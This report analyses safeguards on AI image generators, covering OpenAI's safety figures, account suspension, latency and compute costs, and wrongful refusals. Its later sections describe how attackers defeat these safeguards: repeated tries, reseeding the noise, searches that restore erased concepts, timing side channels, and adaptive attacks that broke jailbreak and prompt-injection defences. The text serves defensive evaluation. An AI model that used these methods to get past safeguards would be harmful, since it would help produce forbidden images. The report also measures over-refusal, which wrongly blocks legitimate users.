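The evidence is better for a change at an earlier stage. The share of prompts that led to a safe image rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, and both increases were statistically significant. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number. About three would normally pass the 5% significance threshold by chance, but 12 passed, including these two.

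The safeguards block requests about some subjects far more often than others. They blocked 89.1% of the prompts for sexual content, while only 10.4% led Sunburst to produce a safe image. For political content, they blocked 9.2% of the prompts, and 90.4% led to a safe image. A fault in the blocking system could therefore be much more serious for sexual content.

Unlike the card for 2.0, this one doesn't give separate results for the prompt check and the image check, so we can't repeat the layering calculation. It also puts jailbreak attempts and image-based requests into the "Other" category, along with religious satire and fabricated pictures of real people. We therefore can't tell much from Sunburst's 1.64% in that category about how well the service handles any one of them.

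OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card for Images 2.6, which came out in November 2026. Results for 2.5 may not apply to the new version. For example, 2.6 can make GIFs, which are short sequences of frames, so checking them involves some of the same problems as checking video.

### What these percentages can't tell us

The two system cards give different rates for how often Images 2.0 lets unsafe images reach the user. The April counts show this happening in about 0.87% of attempts in the ordinary mode, while OpenAI's September figure for the same product is 1.64%. These figures do not show that the safeguards became half as good, or that Images 2.5, at 1.09%, is worse than Images 2.0 was in April.

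The figures are directly comparable only within each table. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two tests used the same prompts, and a harder set would produce more failures. It also counted outcomes differently. In April, it took the images that the grader had judged to be violations and calculated how many the checks would have caught. In September, it divided the prompts into those that produced a safe image, those that the safeguards blocked, and those that produced an unsafe image. The September card doesn't specify the mode used for Images 2.0, and the model's safeguards may have changed between the tests.

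Neither test measures how often unsafe images appear in ordinary use, as OpenAI acknowledges in both cards. If every user were trying to break the rules, multiplying 1.09% by 4 billion would give nearly 44 million unsafe images a week. If only 1 request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, the same failure rate would produce about 4,400. The share of such requests is unknown, so the real number could be well above or below 4,400.

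### From blocked requests to suspended accounts

These tests treat each attempt separately, but a real attacker who keeps trying also keeps setting off the checks. In the tests of Images 2.0, the checks caught about 24 violating images for each one they missed in ordinary mode, compared with seven in thinking mode. Thinking mode therefore gives the company fewer warnings for each successful attack, even though the two modes have almost the same rate of safe outcomes.

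Suppose a service suspended every account after five caught violations. If attempts were independent and succeeded at the same rates as in OpenAI's tests, an attacker would have an 18% chance of getting at least one forbidden image before suspension in the ordinary mode and a 49% chance in the thinking mode. On average, the attacker could make about 24 attempts before the fifth caught violation in the ordinary mode and about 85 in the thinking mode.

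A service could narrow this gap by also counting the requests that its language model had to make safe. OpenAI's figures leave out requests that the prompt check would have stopped but would have produced a safe image anyway, so the number of warnings would be higher than they suggest. Some of those warnings would be mistakes, and a fixed limit of five would eventually suspend many innocent heavy users, which is one reason to have someone review an account before suspending it.

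OpenAI doesn't publish a rule of this kind. Its image system cards describe account enforcement only for biological misuse. OpenAI searches for such misuse using human reviewers and reasoning models with advanced knowledge of biology, and it uses what the monitor finds in images as one signal. It suspends accounts in "some cases" where it finds a continuing pattern, but doesn't define a pattern or say how many accounts it has suspended.

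Besides suspending accounts, companies can interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. OpenAI announced measures of this kind in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026. A company can also limit who gets access, as OpenAI did when it first released Sora 2 by invitation. Controls on access matter because someone who loses one account may be able to open another.

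### Settings for developers

Developers who use OpenAI's generators through the API can choose lighter moderation. *GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst*, a page from Oxen.ai, which resells access to the model, includes a sample request for a picture of a cat on a chair. The sample sets moderation to "low", although such a harmless request should not need it. A developer who copied the code would get the lighter setting without deliberately choosing it.

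The lighter setting doesn't turn the checks off. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the API had blocked a request for a surreal television aerobics show with hosts in goth make-up and leotards, even with moderation set to "low". The developer reported that ChatGPT always succeeded where the API refused. ChatGPT's language model may have reworded the request, or the two products may apply different limits. One complaint isn't enough to explain the difference or show how common such refusals are.

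The error message in that post showed the stage at which the request was blocked, "output", and the category, "sexual". These details help an honest developer, who can see that the prompt passed and the finished image was the problem. They would also help an attacker work out which check to get past next. A developer can limit this risk by logging the details privately and showing users only a general refusal.

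OpenAI's safety results for Images 2.5 don't include separate figures for the "low" setting, so a developer who chooses it can't assume that 1.41% of adversarial prompts to Flare would still lead to an unsafe image. The developer would have to test that setting with the kinds of request the product is likely to receive.

The API's checks also enforce OpenAI's policy, not the developer's. If the colouring-book service used one of OpenAI's models, dragons would not break that policy. The service would have to add its own prompt and output checks, or give the language model that writes its prompts a rule against dragons.

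### Who does what when a company resells a model

When a company resells a generator, there may be three businesses between the model and the user. In Oxen.ai's sample, the developer sends the request to Oxen.ai's address with a key that Oxen.ai issued. The developer may then offer the result to the public in an app. The model's maker controls the generator and its built-in checks, the reseller knows which developer is paying, and the app's developer is the most likely to know who the user is and whether the product is meant for children.

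Account enforcement can be much harder when a reseller sends all its customers' requests through one account, because the company that made the model sees a mixture of abuse and ordinary use from what looks like a single customer. Suspending the account to stop one abuser would also cut off everyone else. The reseller can help by attaching a stable identifier to each user's requests, or by banning abusive users itself.

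The businesses also need to agree on who may choose a lighter moderation setting, who reviews flagged images and who reports illegal ones. If each assumes another is handling a task, it may not get done. The model's maker can't answer these questions for a particular app in the system card, because the maker doesn't control everything the other businesses add or change.

A platform that hosts models with published weights has to check prompts and outputs and ban accounts itself, or leave these tasks to its customers. The hosting company fal, for example, has its own reviewers for flagged images.

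A company's description of its safeguards shows which ones exist, but not how well they work compared with another company's. Even OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 changed between two tests. A fair comparison would test every service with the same prompts and judge, as Zou and colleagues did with six commercial video generators. It would also record the settings, since a developer's version of a service may block less than the public one.

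### Watermarks and provenance data

Services can also mark their images to help people, such as journalists and investigators, trace where an image came from. Marking doesn't stop anyone from making a forbidden image.

OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, to generated images. Software can read this record, but it can easily be lost because it isn't part of the picture itself. A screenshot, for example, copies the picture without the metadata.

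A watermark changes the image itself in ways that people can't see but a detector can recognise. For Images 2.0, OpenAI added an invisible watermark and an internal tool to help determine whether an image came from its products. For Images 2.5, it adopted SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, across ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Using a watermark as well as metadata gives investigators another way to check an image's origin if the metadata is gone.

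A mark that identifies the product doesn't necessarily identify the user, so the company would also need its own records to do that. A picture without a mark isn't necessarily a genuine photograph, because it may have come from a generator that doesn't add one, or someone may have removed the mark. A watermark also wouldn't help the user whose castle came back with a balloon, since it would confirm only that the service had drawn the picture, not who had asked for the balloon.

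## What safeguards cost in time, computing and wrongly refused requests

Adding a check usually makes people wait longer for their pictures, uses more computing and blocks some requests that the service should have allowed. A few lines of algebra are enough to estimate the extra waiting time and computing. Measured figures are harder to find, because companies advertise the speed of their generators but rarely say how long their safeguards take.

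### Running checks in sequence or side by side

Let $t_p$, $t_g$ and $t_o$ be the times needed for the prompt check, generation and the output check. If the service runs them in sequence, a user whose request passes waits

$t_p + t_g + t_o$

The service can instead start drawing while the prompt check is still running, and hold the picture back until the check has finished. The wait is then

$\max(t_p, t_g) + t_o$

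When the prompt check runs at the same time as the generator, the check adds no delay if it finishes first. But whenever the check refuses a request, the service has already done some of the generation.

To see what this wastes, let $c_p$, $c_g$ and $c_o$ be the computing costs of the three stages, and $q$ the share of requests that the prompt check refuses. The expected cost per request is

- in sequence: $c_p + (1 - q)(c_g + c_o)$
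- side by side: $c_p + c_g + (1 - q)c_o$

The difference is $q c_g$, the computing spent on images that are never shown. The service can reduce it by cancelling generation as soon as the check refuses the request. If generation uses computing at a steady rate, the waste falls to $q c_g \min(1, t_p/t_g)$.

OpenAI says that the Flare version of Images 2.6, released in November 2026, can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. In the laboratory tests by Jin and colleagues, one small text classifier took 18 milliseconds and a language-model check took about 1.4 seconds. The classifier would add 0.3% to the wait if it ran before a six-second generation, and the language model would add about 23%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the six seconds include its own checks. If they do, generation alone takes less time and both percentages should be somewhat higher.

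The table uses the 1.4-second check, the six-second generator and an assumed one-second output check. It gives computing in seconds per request and, for simplicity, counts a second of work at any stage as the same amount of computing.

| Arrangement | Wait for a permitted picture | Computing, 1% refused | Computing, 50% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 8.4 s | 8.33 s | 4.9 s |
| Side by side | 7.0 s | 8.39 s | 7.9 s |
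| Side by side, with cancelling | 7.0 s | 8.34 s | 5.6 s |

When the check refuses only 1% of requests, running it alongside generation shortens the wait by 1.4 seconds and uses less than 1% more computing. When it refuses half of them, this uses 61% more computing, or 14% more if the service cancels generation when a request is refused. A service could therefore start generating immediately for most users, but wait for the check first for accounts with many recent refusals.

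OpenAI's system cards describe the sequential arrangement, in which the service checks a request before passing it to the generator. OpenAI's counts for Images 2.0 give some idea of how much image generation this saves. On prompts designed to break the rules, the image check alone would have discarded 598 of 3,112 finished images in the ordinary mode, and adding the prompt check would have reduced that to 129. In the thinking mode, the share of images discarded would have fallen from 5.1% to 2.6%. The thinking mode discards fewer images but uses extra computing to reason about each request, and OpenAI doesn't say how much.

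Response times can reveal which safeguard acted, as Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) found with OpenAI's DALL·E models in *Exposing the Guardrails*. A service can hide this by delaying its quick refusals, but that makes some users wait longer than necessary.

### Why faster generators make the same check weigh more

A prompt check that runs before generation increases the total time by the fraction $t_p/t_g$, where $t_p$ is the time the check takes and $t_g$ is the time generation takes. If the generator becomes three times as fast and the check stays the same, this fraction triples.

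Image generators have sped up quickly, so a fixed delay for safety checks now adds proportionally more to the wait. OpenAI reports that Images 2.5 reduced generation time by up to 50% compared with Images 2.0, and that Images 2.6 is 50% faster again. If "50% faster" means one and a half times the speed, a picture that takes six seconds now could have taken 18 seconds with Images 2.0. The 1.4-second check would have added 8% to the wait then, compared with 23% now. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* reports that the company's Flash model is 2.8 times faster than OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 at medium quality, so any fixed delay would be about 2.8 times as large relative to generation time.

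Running the check alongside generation hides the delay only if generation takes longer than the check. If a generator needed just half a second, the user would still wait 1.4 seconds for the check. Cancelling refused requests would also save no computing, because every picture would be finished before the check was.

By contrast, steering inside the generator that needs an extra pass at every denoising step adds a delay that shrinks as each pass gets faster. That delay shrinks much less when developers distil the generator to need fewer passes per step, as the earlier calculation showed.

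Checks are getting faster too, and their speed depends heavily on the hardware and software used to run them. OpenRouter's *OpenAI*, a page on a marketplace for hosted models, lists two companies that run gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's downloadable safety reasoning models. One company's version starts responding after 0.36 seconds and produces 212 tokens a second, while the other starts after 0.17 seconds and produces 603. If the reasoning and verdict together come to 300 tokens, the slower version takes about 1.8 seconds and the faster one about 0.7. That would add about 30% or 11% to a generation that takes six seconds.

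The page also allows an estimate of the cost. If each check reads a 2,000-token policy and a 100-token prompt, then writes 300 tokens, the slower version would cost about $0.0002 per check, or roughly $830,000 a week for 4 billion checks. A company of OpenAI's size would run the model itself and presumably pay less than the advertised price.

The best published figure for computing in production is still OpenAI's statement that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing in some launches. At 16%, the safeguard adds 19% to the computing the product would need without it (16/84). OpenAI doesn't say whether any of those launches involved images. Its system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 list the checks but give no timings. Timings for individual safeguards, including EDGE-Shield and the steering methods, come from laboratories, where researchers usually process requests under much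 simpler conditions than those of a busy service.

### Ways to make checking cheaper

The largest saving comes from giving the expensive check fewer requests. A small classifier can clear the prompts it scores as harmless and send the doubtful ones to a language model. If the classifier takes $t_1$, the language model takes $t_2$, and the classifier sends on a share $a$, the average time is

$t_1 + a t_2$

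If an 18-millisecond classifier checks every prompt and sends 5% of them on to a language model that takes 1.4 seconds, the average check takes 0.088 seconds. This adds 1.5% to the average wait for a picture that takes six seconds to generate, whereas running the language model on every prompt would add 23%.

However, the average delay in this example combines an extra 0.018 seconds for 95% of people with an extra 1.4 seconds for the other 5%. Because forbidden requests are rare, most of those who wait longer will have asked for something harmless that resembles a forbidden subject, such as the dragon fruit in the colouring-book service.

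This arrangement also misses any violation that the classifier clears. If the classifier forwards 95% of violating prompts to the language model, and the model catches 90% of those, the service catches 85.5%. The operator can make the classifier stricter, but it will then forward more harmless prompts too. If it forwarded half of all prompts, the average check would take 0.72 seconds, and about half of the time saved would be lost.

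A smaller checker needs less computing for each request. Developers can distil one from a large model or train a small safety model directly. They can also reduce computing by designing a model so that only part of it runs at a time. For example, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token, according to its page in Microsoft's model catalogue.

This reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. On the simpler tests described earlier, the 20-billion-parameter model came within two points of OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a harder test, in which each model applied several policies to a text at once and scored a point only if it was right about all of them.

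| Model | Right under every policy |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, without extra training to apply policies | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without extra training to apply policies | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |

Specialised training improved the small model by 11.5 points, while switching from the small safety model to the large one added only 2.7. A company with little computing to spare should therefore train a small checker on its own kind of decision before moving to a larger one. The remaining gap of 8.6 points to Safety Reasoner is substantial. A company could try giving the small model one policy at a time, but it would then have to run the model several times for each request.

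A small checker may also be easier to manipulate. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the models produce a phrase that higher-ranking instructions told them to withhold. The large safety model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the small one in 51.2%. OpenAI ran this test with the models acting as chat assistants, a use it doesn't recommend, so the figures don't measure how often someone could change a verdict. But some users will try to get prohibited prompts approved, so a company that switches to a smaller checker should test whether they can manipulate its verdicts.

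Operators can also set these models to low, medium or high reasoning effort. Lower effort should mean fewer tokens and a shorter wait. On a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, the small safety model averaged 72.2% at low effort and 76.8% at high. OpenAI doesn't publish the same comparison for moderation, where the loss could be different.

Batching, or processing several requests together, uses a graphics processor more efficiently. The first request in a batch has to wait for the others to arrive, so the benefit depends on the size of the service. At 4 billion images a week, OpenAI's users make about 6,600 images a second. If each image needed one check and all the requests went into one queue, a batch of 32 would fill in about 5 milliseconds. A small company with one request a second would need about half a minute to fill the same batch, so it would have to use tiny batches or share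 a checker with other companies.

One way to avoid repeated work is to store the calculations that a language model has already done for the written policy, so that it has to process only the new prompt. The faster host on OpenRouter charges half price for stored input, which would lower the price of a check by about 30% in the example with a 2,000-token policy. The verdict should stay the same, but the policy has to come first and remain identical between requests. A service that adapted the opening of its policy to each user would lose most of the saving.

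A service can save more by storing the verdict itself. This could work well for ChatGPT's shared prompts, which let thousands of people apply one popular idea to their own photographs, because the service would need to check the shared text only once. But a wrong verdict would affect everyone who used the prompt until someone corrected it, and the service would need to clear stored verdicts whenever its rules changed. It would also still need to check each new photograph together with the text, because a harmless sentence can have a different meaning with another picture.

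Early stopping relies on a rough estimate of the picture. It can also use more computing than it saves when few pictures break the rules, as the calculations for EDGE-Shield showed.

Finally, a service can deliver the picture first and review it later, which removes $t_o$ from the wait. The review still needs computing, but the service can run it at quiet times or check only a sample. Checking one picture in ten would cut the work by 90% but leave nine in ten violations unexamined. The user will also have already received any violation that the review finds.

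### Counting wrong refusals as a cost

In the formulas for computing use, a higher refusal rate always lowers the total, because the service doesn't generate an image for a refused request. The formulas don't distinguish between correct and mistaken refusals, so a service that tried to minimise only time and computing would have an incentive to refuse too much. The reduction might be smaller in practice, since people often reword a refused request and try again.

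OpenAI's tests from March 2025 show that the trade-off can be steep. The company first ran its image generator with only the checks on prompts and outputs, then also let the chat model refuse requests before generation started.

| Test prompts | Safe outcomes without chat refusals | Safe outcomes with them | Permitted requests accepted without them | Permitted requests accepted with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
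| From testers trying to break the rules | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| From automated attack conversations | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Resembling ordinary use | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the testers' prompts, the added layer cut unsafe outcomes by more than a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised wrong refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. The trade-off was worse in the automated conversations, where wrong refusals rose by 6.9 percentage points and unsafe outcomes fell by 0.6 points.

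On prompts that resembled ordinary use, both changes were only 0.3 points. Because permitted requests vastly outnumber forbidden ones, equal percentages can still mean many more wrongly refused requests than unsafe pictures prevented. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is forbidden, and the chat refusals prevent an unsafe picture in 0.3% of those cases and wrongly refuse 0.3% of the other requests. In a million requests, they would prevent 3 unsafe pictures and refuse about 3,000 permitted requests.

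On those assumptions, the layer is worth having only if one unsafe picture does more harm than 1,000 wrong refusals. Most people would accept that many refusals to prevent a sexual image of a child, but they are harder to justify for preventing a horror-film poster with slightly too much blood. A service could set a different level of caution for each subject instead of making the chat model refuse more requests on every subject. The figures are also uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't say how many ordinary-use prompts it tested, and a difference of 0.3 points could be partly chance.

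At 4 billion images a week, each additional 0.1% wrongly blocked amounts to about 4 million images. If the output check made those mistakes, the service would already have generated the images, wasting about 6,700 hours of generation every week at six seconds per image.

If the 0.3-point increase from the 2025 test held, the service would wrongly refuse 12 million more requests a week. That estimate may well be too high for today's service. OpenAI has since changed both the generator and its safeguards. It also chose the test prompts from various safety categories, so they may have included fewer ordinary requests, such as birthday cards and product photographs, than real traffic does.

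### Which subjects and users bear the cost

The chat model's refusals blocked a larger share of permitted requests on some subjects than on others. On testers' prompts about violent, abusive or hateful imagery, they reduced acceptance of permitted requests from 91.7% to 79.5%, while safe outcomes rose from 91.4% to 95.2%. On prompts about erotic content, acceptance fell only from 91.2% to 88.4%, and safe outcomes rose from 97.1% to 97.9%.

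OpenAI's policy allowed some fictional violence and some use of hateful symbols in teaching, so the people most likely to be wrongly refused in this area probably include illustrators, game designers and history teachers. This is an inference from the subjects of the requests, because OpenAI's tests didn't record who would normally make them.

Another risk was that the service would mistake young-looking adults for children. At launch, it didn't let anyone edit an uploaded photograph of a child, so an adult mistaken for one couldn't edit their own picture, however harmless the edit. OpenAI had tuned its classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier labelled about 1,350 of the nearly 4,000 test images "photorealistic child", and that about 270 of those labels were wrong. At most 206 of the wrongly labelled images were photographs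 of adults, because the classifier mislabelled 206 adults in total. The rest must have been other images, such as drawings.

OpenAI also limits what people can make if it believes they may be under 18. Some of those limits are deliberate policy for children, so they don't count as over-refusal. An adult mistaken for a teenager would get the same limits, but OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens with its image service.

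Wrong refusals can also vary by language. In their dialect tests, Kim and colleagues found that one open classifier wrongly blocked far more harmless prompts in some varieties of English than in others. Using smaller models to save computing could widen such gaps. On the general-knowledge test at low reasoning effort, OpenAI's small safety model scored 5.3 points below the large one in Spanish and 12.1 points below it in Swahili. The test didn't involve moderation, so it doesn't show how many Swahili speakers a small checker would wrongly refuse. Still, the result is a good reason for a company to measure errors separately in each language before it replaces a large checker with a small one.

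OpenAI hasn't published rates of wrongly refused requests by age, language or country for its image generators, and its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't give an overall rate either. The nearest evidence is the share of adversarial prompts that the safeguards blocked, which fell from 23.1% with Images 2.0 to 19.2% with the Flare version of Images 2.5. For prompts about hate, it fell from 16.9% to 10.1% with no measured loss of safety, as the share that led to an unsafe image stayed at 0.36%. But OpenAI designed all these prompts to produce forbidden images, so the figures don't measure how often the safeguards refuse acceptable requests.

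## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

OpenAI's test prompts are fixed, but a real attacker can change a refused request and try again. Testing with a fixed list of attack prompts therefore tends to overstate safety, especially if the developers used similar prompts to build the defence.

Suppose the colouring-book service collects 1,000 disguised requests for dragons and trains a filter until it stops them all. The service then knows that the filter stops those 1,000 disguises, but much less about whether it will stop the next one, which somebody will write after seeing what the filter blocks.

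### Where the demand for adaptive tests came from

In the 2010s, researchers found that small changes to a picture could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Many teams proposed defences and tested them against existing attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that other researchers regularly broke these defences, including ones published at leading conferences, with variants of simple, known attacks.

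Researchers adopted an old rule from cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They also found that training a model on a fixed set of old attacks gives little protection against new ones. Training worked better when developers kept searching for new attacks throughout, but only against the kinds of attack they searched for.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that work on language models has neglected these lessons. Developers often test defences with old attack prompts, or with a general search program that they run with little computing power and don't adapt to the defence.

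### What a test has to state

An attack success rate means little without the conditions behind it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper on language models, want testers to define what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and what resources they have. For an image service, that comes down to five questions:

- Does the attacker know which safeguards the service runs and how they work?
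- Can the attacker only send requests, or also read the model's internal numbers or change its weights?
- How many tries does the attacker get for each goal?
- After a failed try, does the attacker see a bare refusal, the stage that blocked the request, or the filter's score?
- Does the attacker want one particular picture, or would any forbidden picture do?

An attack can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence that runs a language model twice and compares its actions. Their automated search beat it in 76% of cases without knowing how it worked, and in 95% with full knowledge of the design.

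The number of tries can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 tries at each goal and another scored 31% with one try. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method was better.

### What a hundred tries can do

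If each try succeeds with probability $s$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$1 - (1 - s)^n$

In OpenAI's tests, 1.09% of adversarial prompts led the Sunburst version of Images 2.5 to show an unsafe image. An attacker could still get an unsafe image by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1.09% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 10% after 10 attempts, 67% after 100 and 96% after 300.

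But real attempts aren't independent. Some forbidden requests are much easier to get through than others, and an average doesn't show this. Suppose that 5% of the test prompts each succeed 21.8% of the time and the rest never do. The average is still 1.09%, but an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen prompt 100 times has only about a 5% chance of success. If 1.09% of the prompts always work and the others never do, repetition doesn't help.

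The 67% figure is therefore an upper limit on the average for an attacker who repeats a single prompt, and about right for one who tries 100 different prompts like OpenAI's and would accept any forbidden picture. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than either, because the chance of success would rise with each try.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition alone as an attack. They sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts, undisguised, to Llama 2, an older chat model, and collected 50 answers to each with the randomness setting raised. An automated judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study of the same model and prompts had reported 31% for single tries, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries each. The two studies used different judges, and many of the prompts were fairly innocent, but much of the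 best method's apparent success may still have come from the number of tries.

In an image generator, the random starting noise has a similar effect. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, studied models from which developers had erased a subject. They took prompts that had produced nothing forbidden with one fixed starting noise, then changed only the noise. Depending on the erasure method, the subject came back in up to 55% of the new pictures. Nobody had disguised the prompts, and an ordinary user could have got the same result by generating the image again.

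A test that generates one image per prompt will miss many failures that occur only with some starting noises. If a prompt produces the forbidden subject from a quarter of all starting noises, a one-image test has a 75% chance of missing the failure, and a five-image test has a 24% chance.

Komaei Koma and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train models to erase a subject. The training software picks starting noises at random, but only some of them produce the subject. As a result, many training steps teach the model little. The researchers instead run a classifier on each training picture and give more weight to the noises that still produce the subject. Across four erasure methods, this cut the rate at which nudity returned under new noise by 67% on average.

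### How suspending accounts changes the sum

An attacker on a hosted service also has to avoid losing the account. Let $s$ be the share of tries that succeed, $b$ the share that the safeguards block, and $k$ the number of blocked requests after which the service suspends an account. The remaining tries produce harmless pictures and count neither way. If tries are independent, the chance of at least one success before suspension is

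$1 - \left(\dfrac{b}{b + s}\right)^k$

Sunburst's safeguards blocked 21.9% of the test prompts, so 100 tries would trigger about 22 blocks. If the service suspended accounts after five blocks, an attacker's chance of success would fall from 67% to 22%. With the faster Flare version, the chance under the same rule would be 30%, because Flare's safeguards blocked fewer prompts and let slightly more unsafe images through.

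These figures assume that a suspended attacker can't open a new account. Someone who could open five accounts in a row would have a 70% chance of success with Sunburst, slightly higher than with 100 tries on an account that the service never suspends. The value of suspension therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to get a new account. An attacker may also learn to choose requests that produce a harmless picture when they fail, since those failures don't count towards suspension.

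OpenAI's published percentages don't include the effect of suspension. A company that relies on suspension should measure its effect, because a test that sends each prompt once doesn't measure it.

### What stronger tests found about erasure

Concept erasure has had some of the most thorough tests, because researchers can download the edited models and examine them in several ways. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used each of seven methods to erase ten objects, such as a church and a golf ball, and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring the erased concepts back.

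The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased subject. For the searches, a program looked for a prompt or an embedding that would make the edited model draw the subject again. In the column for unfinished pictures, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated subjects, so higher is better there.

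| Method | Ordinary prompts | Searched prompts | Searched embeddings | Unfinished pictures | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD, whole image network | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
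| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods look successful. RECE also looks good against prompts found by search, but a search for embeddings brought the subject back in 58.2% of RECE's pictures. A paper that tested RECE only with prompts could have called it robust.

Lu and colleagues suggest that methods for removing a subject work in two ways. Some mostly redirect the model when a prompt names the subject, so the knowledge remains and another input can reach it. Others make the model less likely to generate the subject at all, which holds up better but does more damage to nearby subjects. The last column supports this, since the three methods that best resisted the embedding search were also the worst at drawing unrelated things.

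Some columns are less relevant to a commercial service, whose users can't normally supply embeddings or a picture half drawn by the unedited model. Those tests are most useful for models with published weights. After 10 steps, the half-drawn picture may already contain much of the subject, so completing it is weaker evidence that the edited model retains the subject than drawing it from words. The sample is small, and Lu and colleagues didn't test abstract subjects such as violence.

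Users can sometimes bring back an erased subject without special access to embeddings, by changing the drawing procedure. Some standard procedures add a little noise at each step and others add none. With the narrower version of ESD, the subject reappeared in about 20% of pictures when the procedure added noise. Developers should therefore test the defence with every drawing procedure that users can choose.

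Adversarial training usually helps, as the earlier results for Receler and AdvUnlearn showed. But AdvUnlearn needs a lot of computation, according to *SPEED* (2025), a paper on a faster erasure method. Receler puts its protection in an added module, which makes it especially vulnerable to an attacker who has the weights. Receler's low rate under optimised prompts in *M-ErasureBench* is therefore little reassurance to a developer who plans to publish the model.

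### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In the broadest adaptive evaluation, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues adapted the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it a large computing budget. They used several kinds of automated search, and also ran an online contest with more than 500 people.

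Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two that add protective instructions to the prompt had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but an adapted search raised this to above 95%. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four separate filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a selected group of tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

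A search can try many candidates for each goal, so these rates measure whether a determined attacker can eventually get past the defences, not how often a single attempt works. They therefore aren't comparable with OpenAI's 1.09%.

Much of this should carry over to image and video services, because their prompt checks are often small text classifiers built like the filters in the study. The language models they use to rewrite prompts, read web pages and judge requests face the same attacks as any other language model. Nasr and colleagues also found that stacking several filters didn't stop their attacks, so adding more checks that read the same text may not protect a service.

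The 90% figure itself probably doesn't apply to image services. An attacker there has to get a request past the prompt check, obtain a picture that still shows the forbidden thing, and get that picture past an output check. These aims conflict, as the tests of SafeGuider showed, and a check on pictures can catch what a check on words misses. In the searches against filters, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score after each try, whereas most image services return only a picture or a refusal. The study also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and wouldn't be suspended.

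None of this makes an image service safe. *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that security researchers found in October 2026 that they could get recent image models from both companies to produce nude images fairly consistently, despite the safeguards. The article gives no success rate or number of tries, so the size of the weakness is unclear.

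### Who decides what counts as a success

A test can produce thousands of pictures, so most researchers let a model decide which of them break the rules. That judge makes mistakes too. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $R$ the judge's recall and $F$ its false-positive rate. The rate that the test reports will on average be

$R\alpha + F(1 - \alpha)$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how one of two equally safe systems can appear less safe. In their example, attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so attacks appear to succeed 60% of the time on one and 46% on the other.

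The judge's false-positive rate matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5% and the judge has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The measured rate will be about 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the recorded failures will be harmless pictures. We can't tell whether OpenAI's 1.09% is too high or too low, because OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may contain errors but doesn't publish the error rates.

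Published measurements suggest that automated judges can be unreliable, though these measurements were made on language models. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task had 97.4% recall and 83.5% precision. Three general language models had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. Dividing a judge's recall by its precision gives its count of successful attacks as a share of the human count. The classifier would therefore count about 17% more successes than people did, while the least sensitive language model would count roughly 7% of the human total, so the same defence could look weak or nearly perfect depending on the judge.

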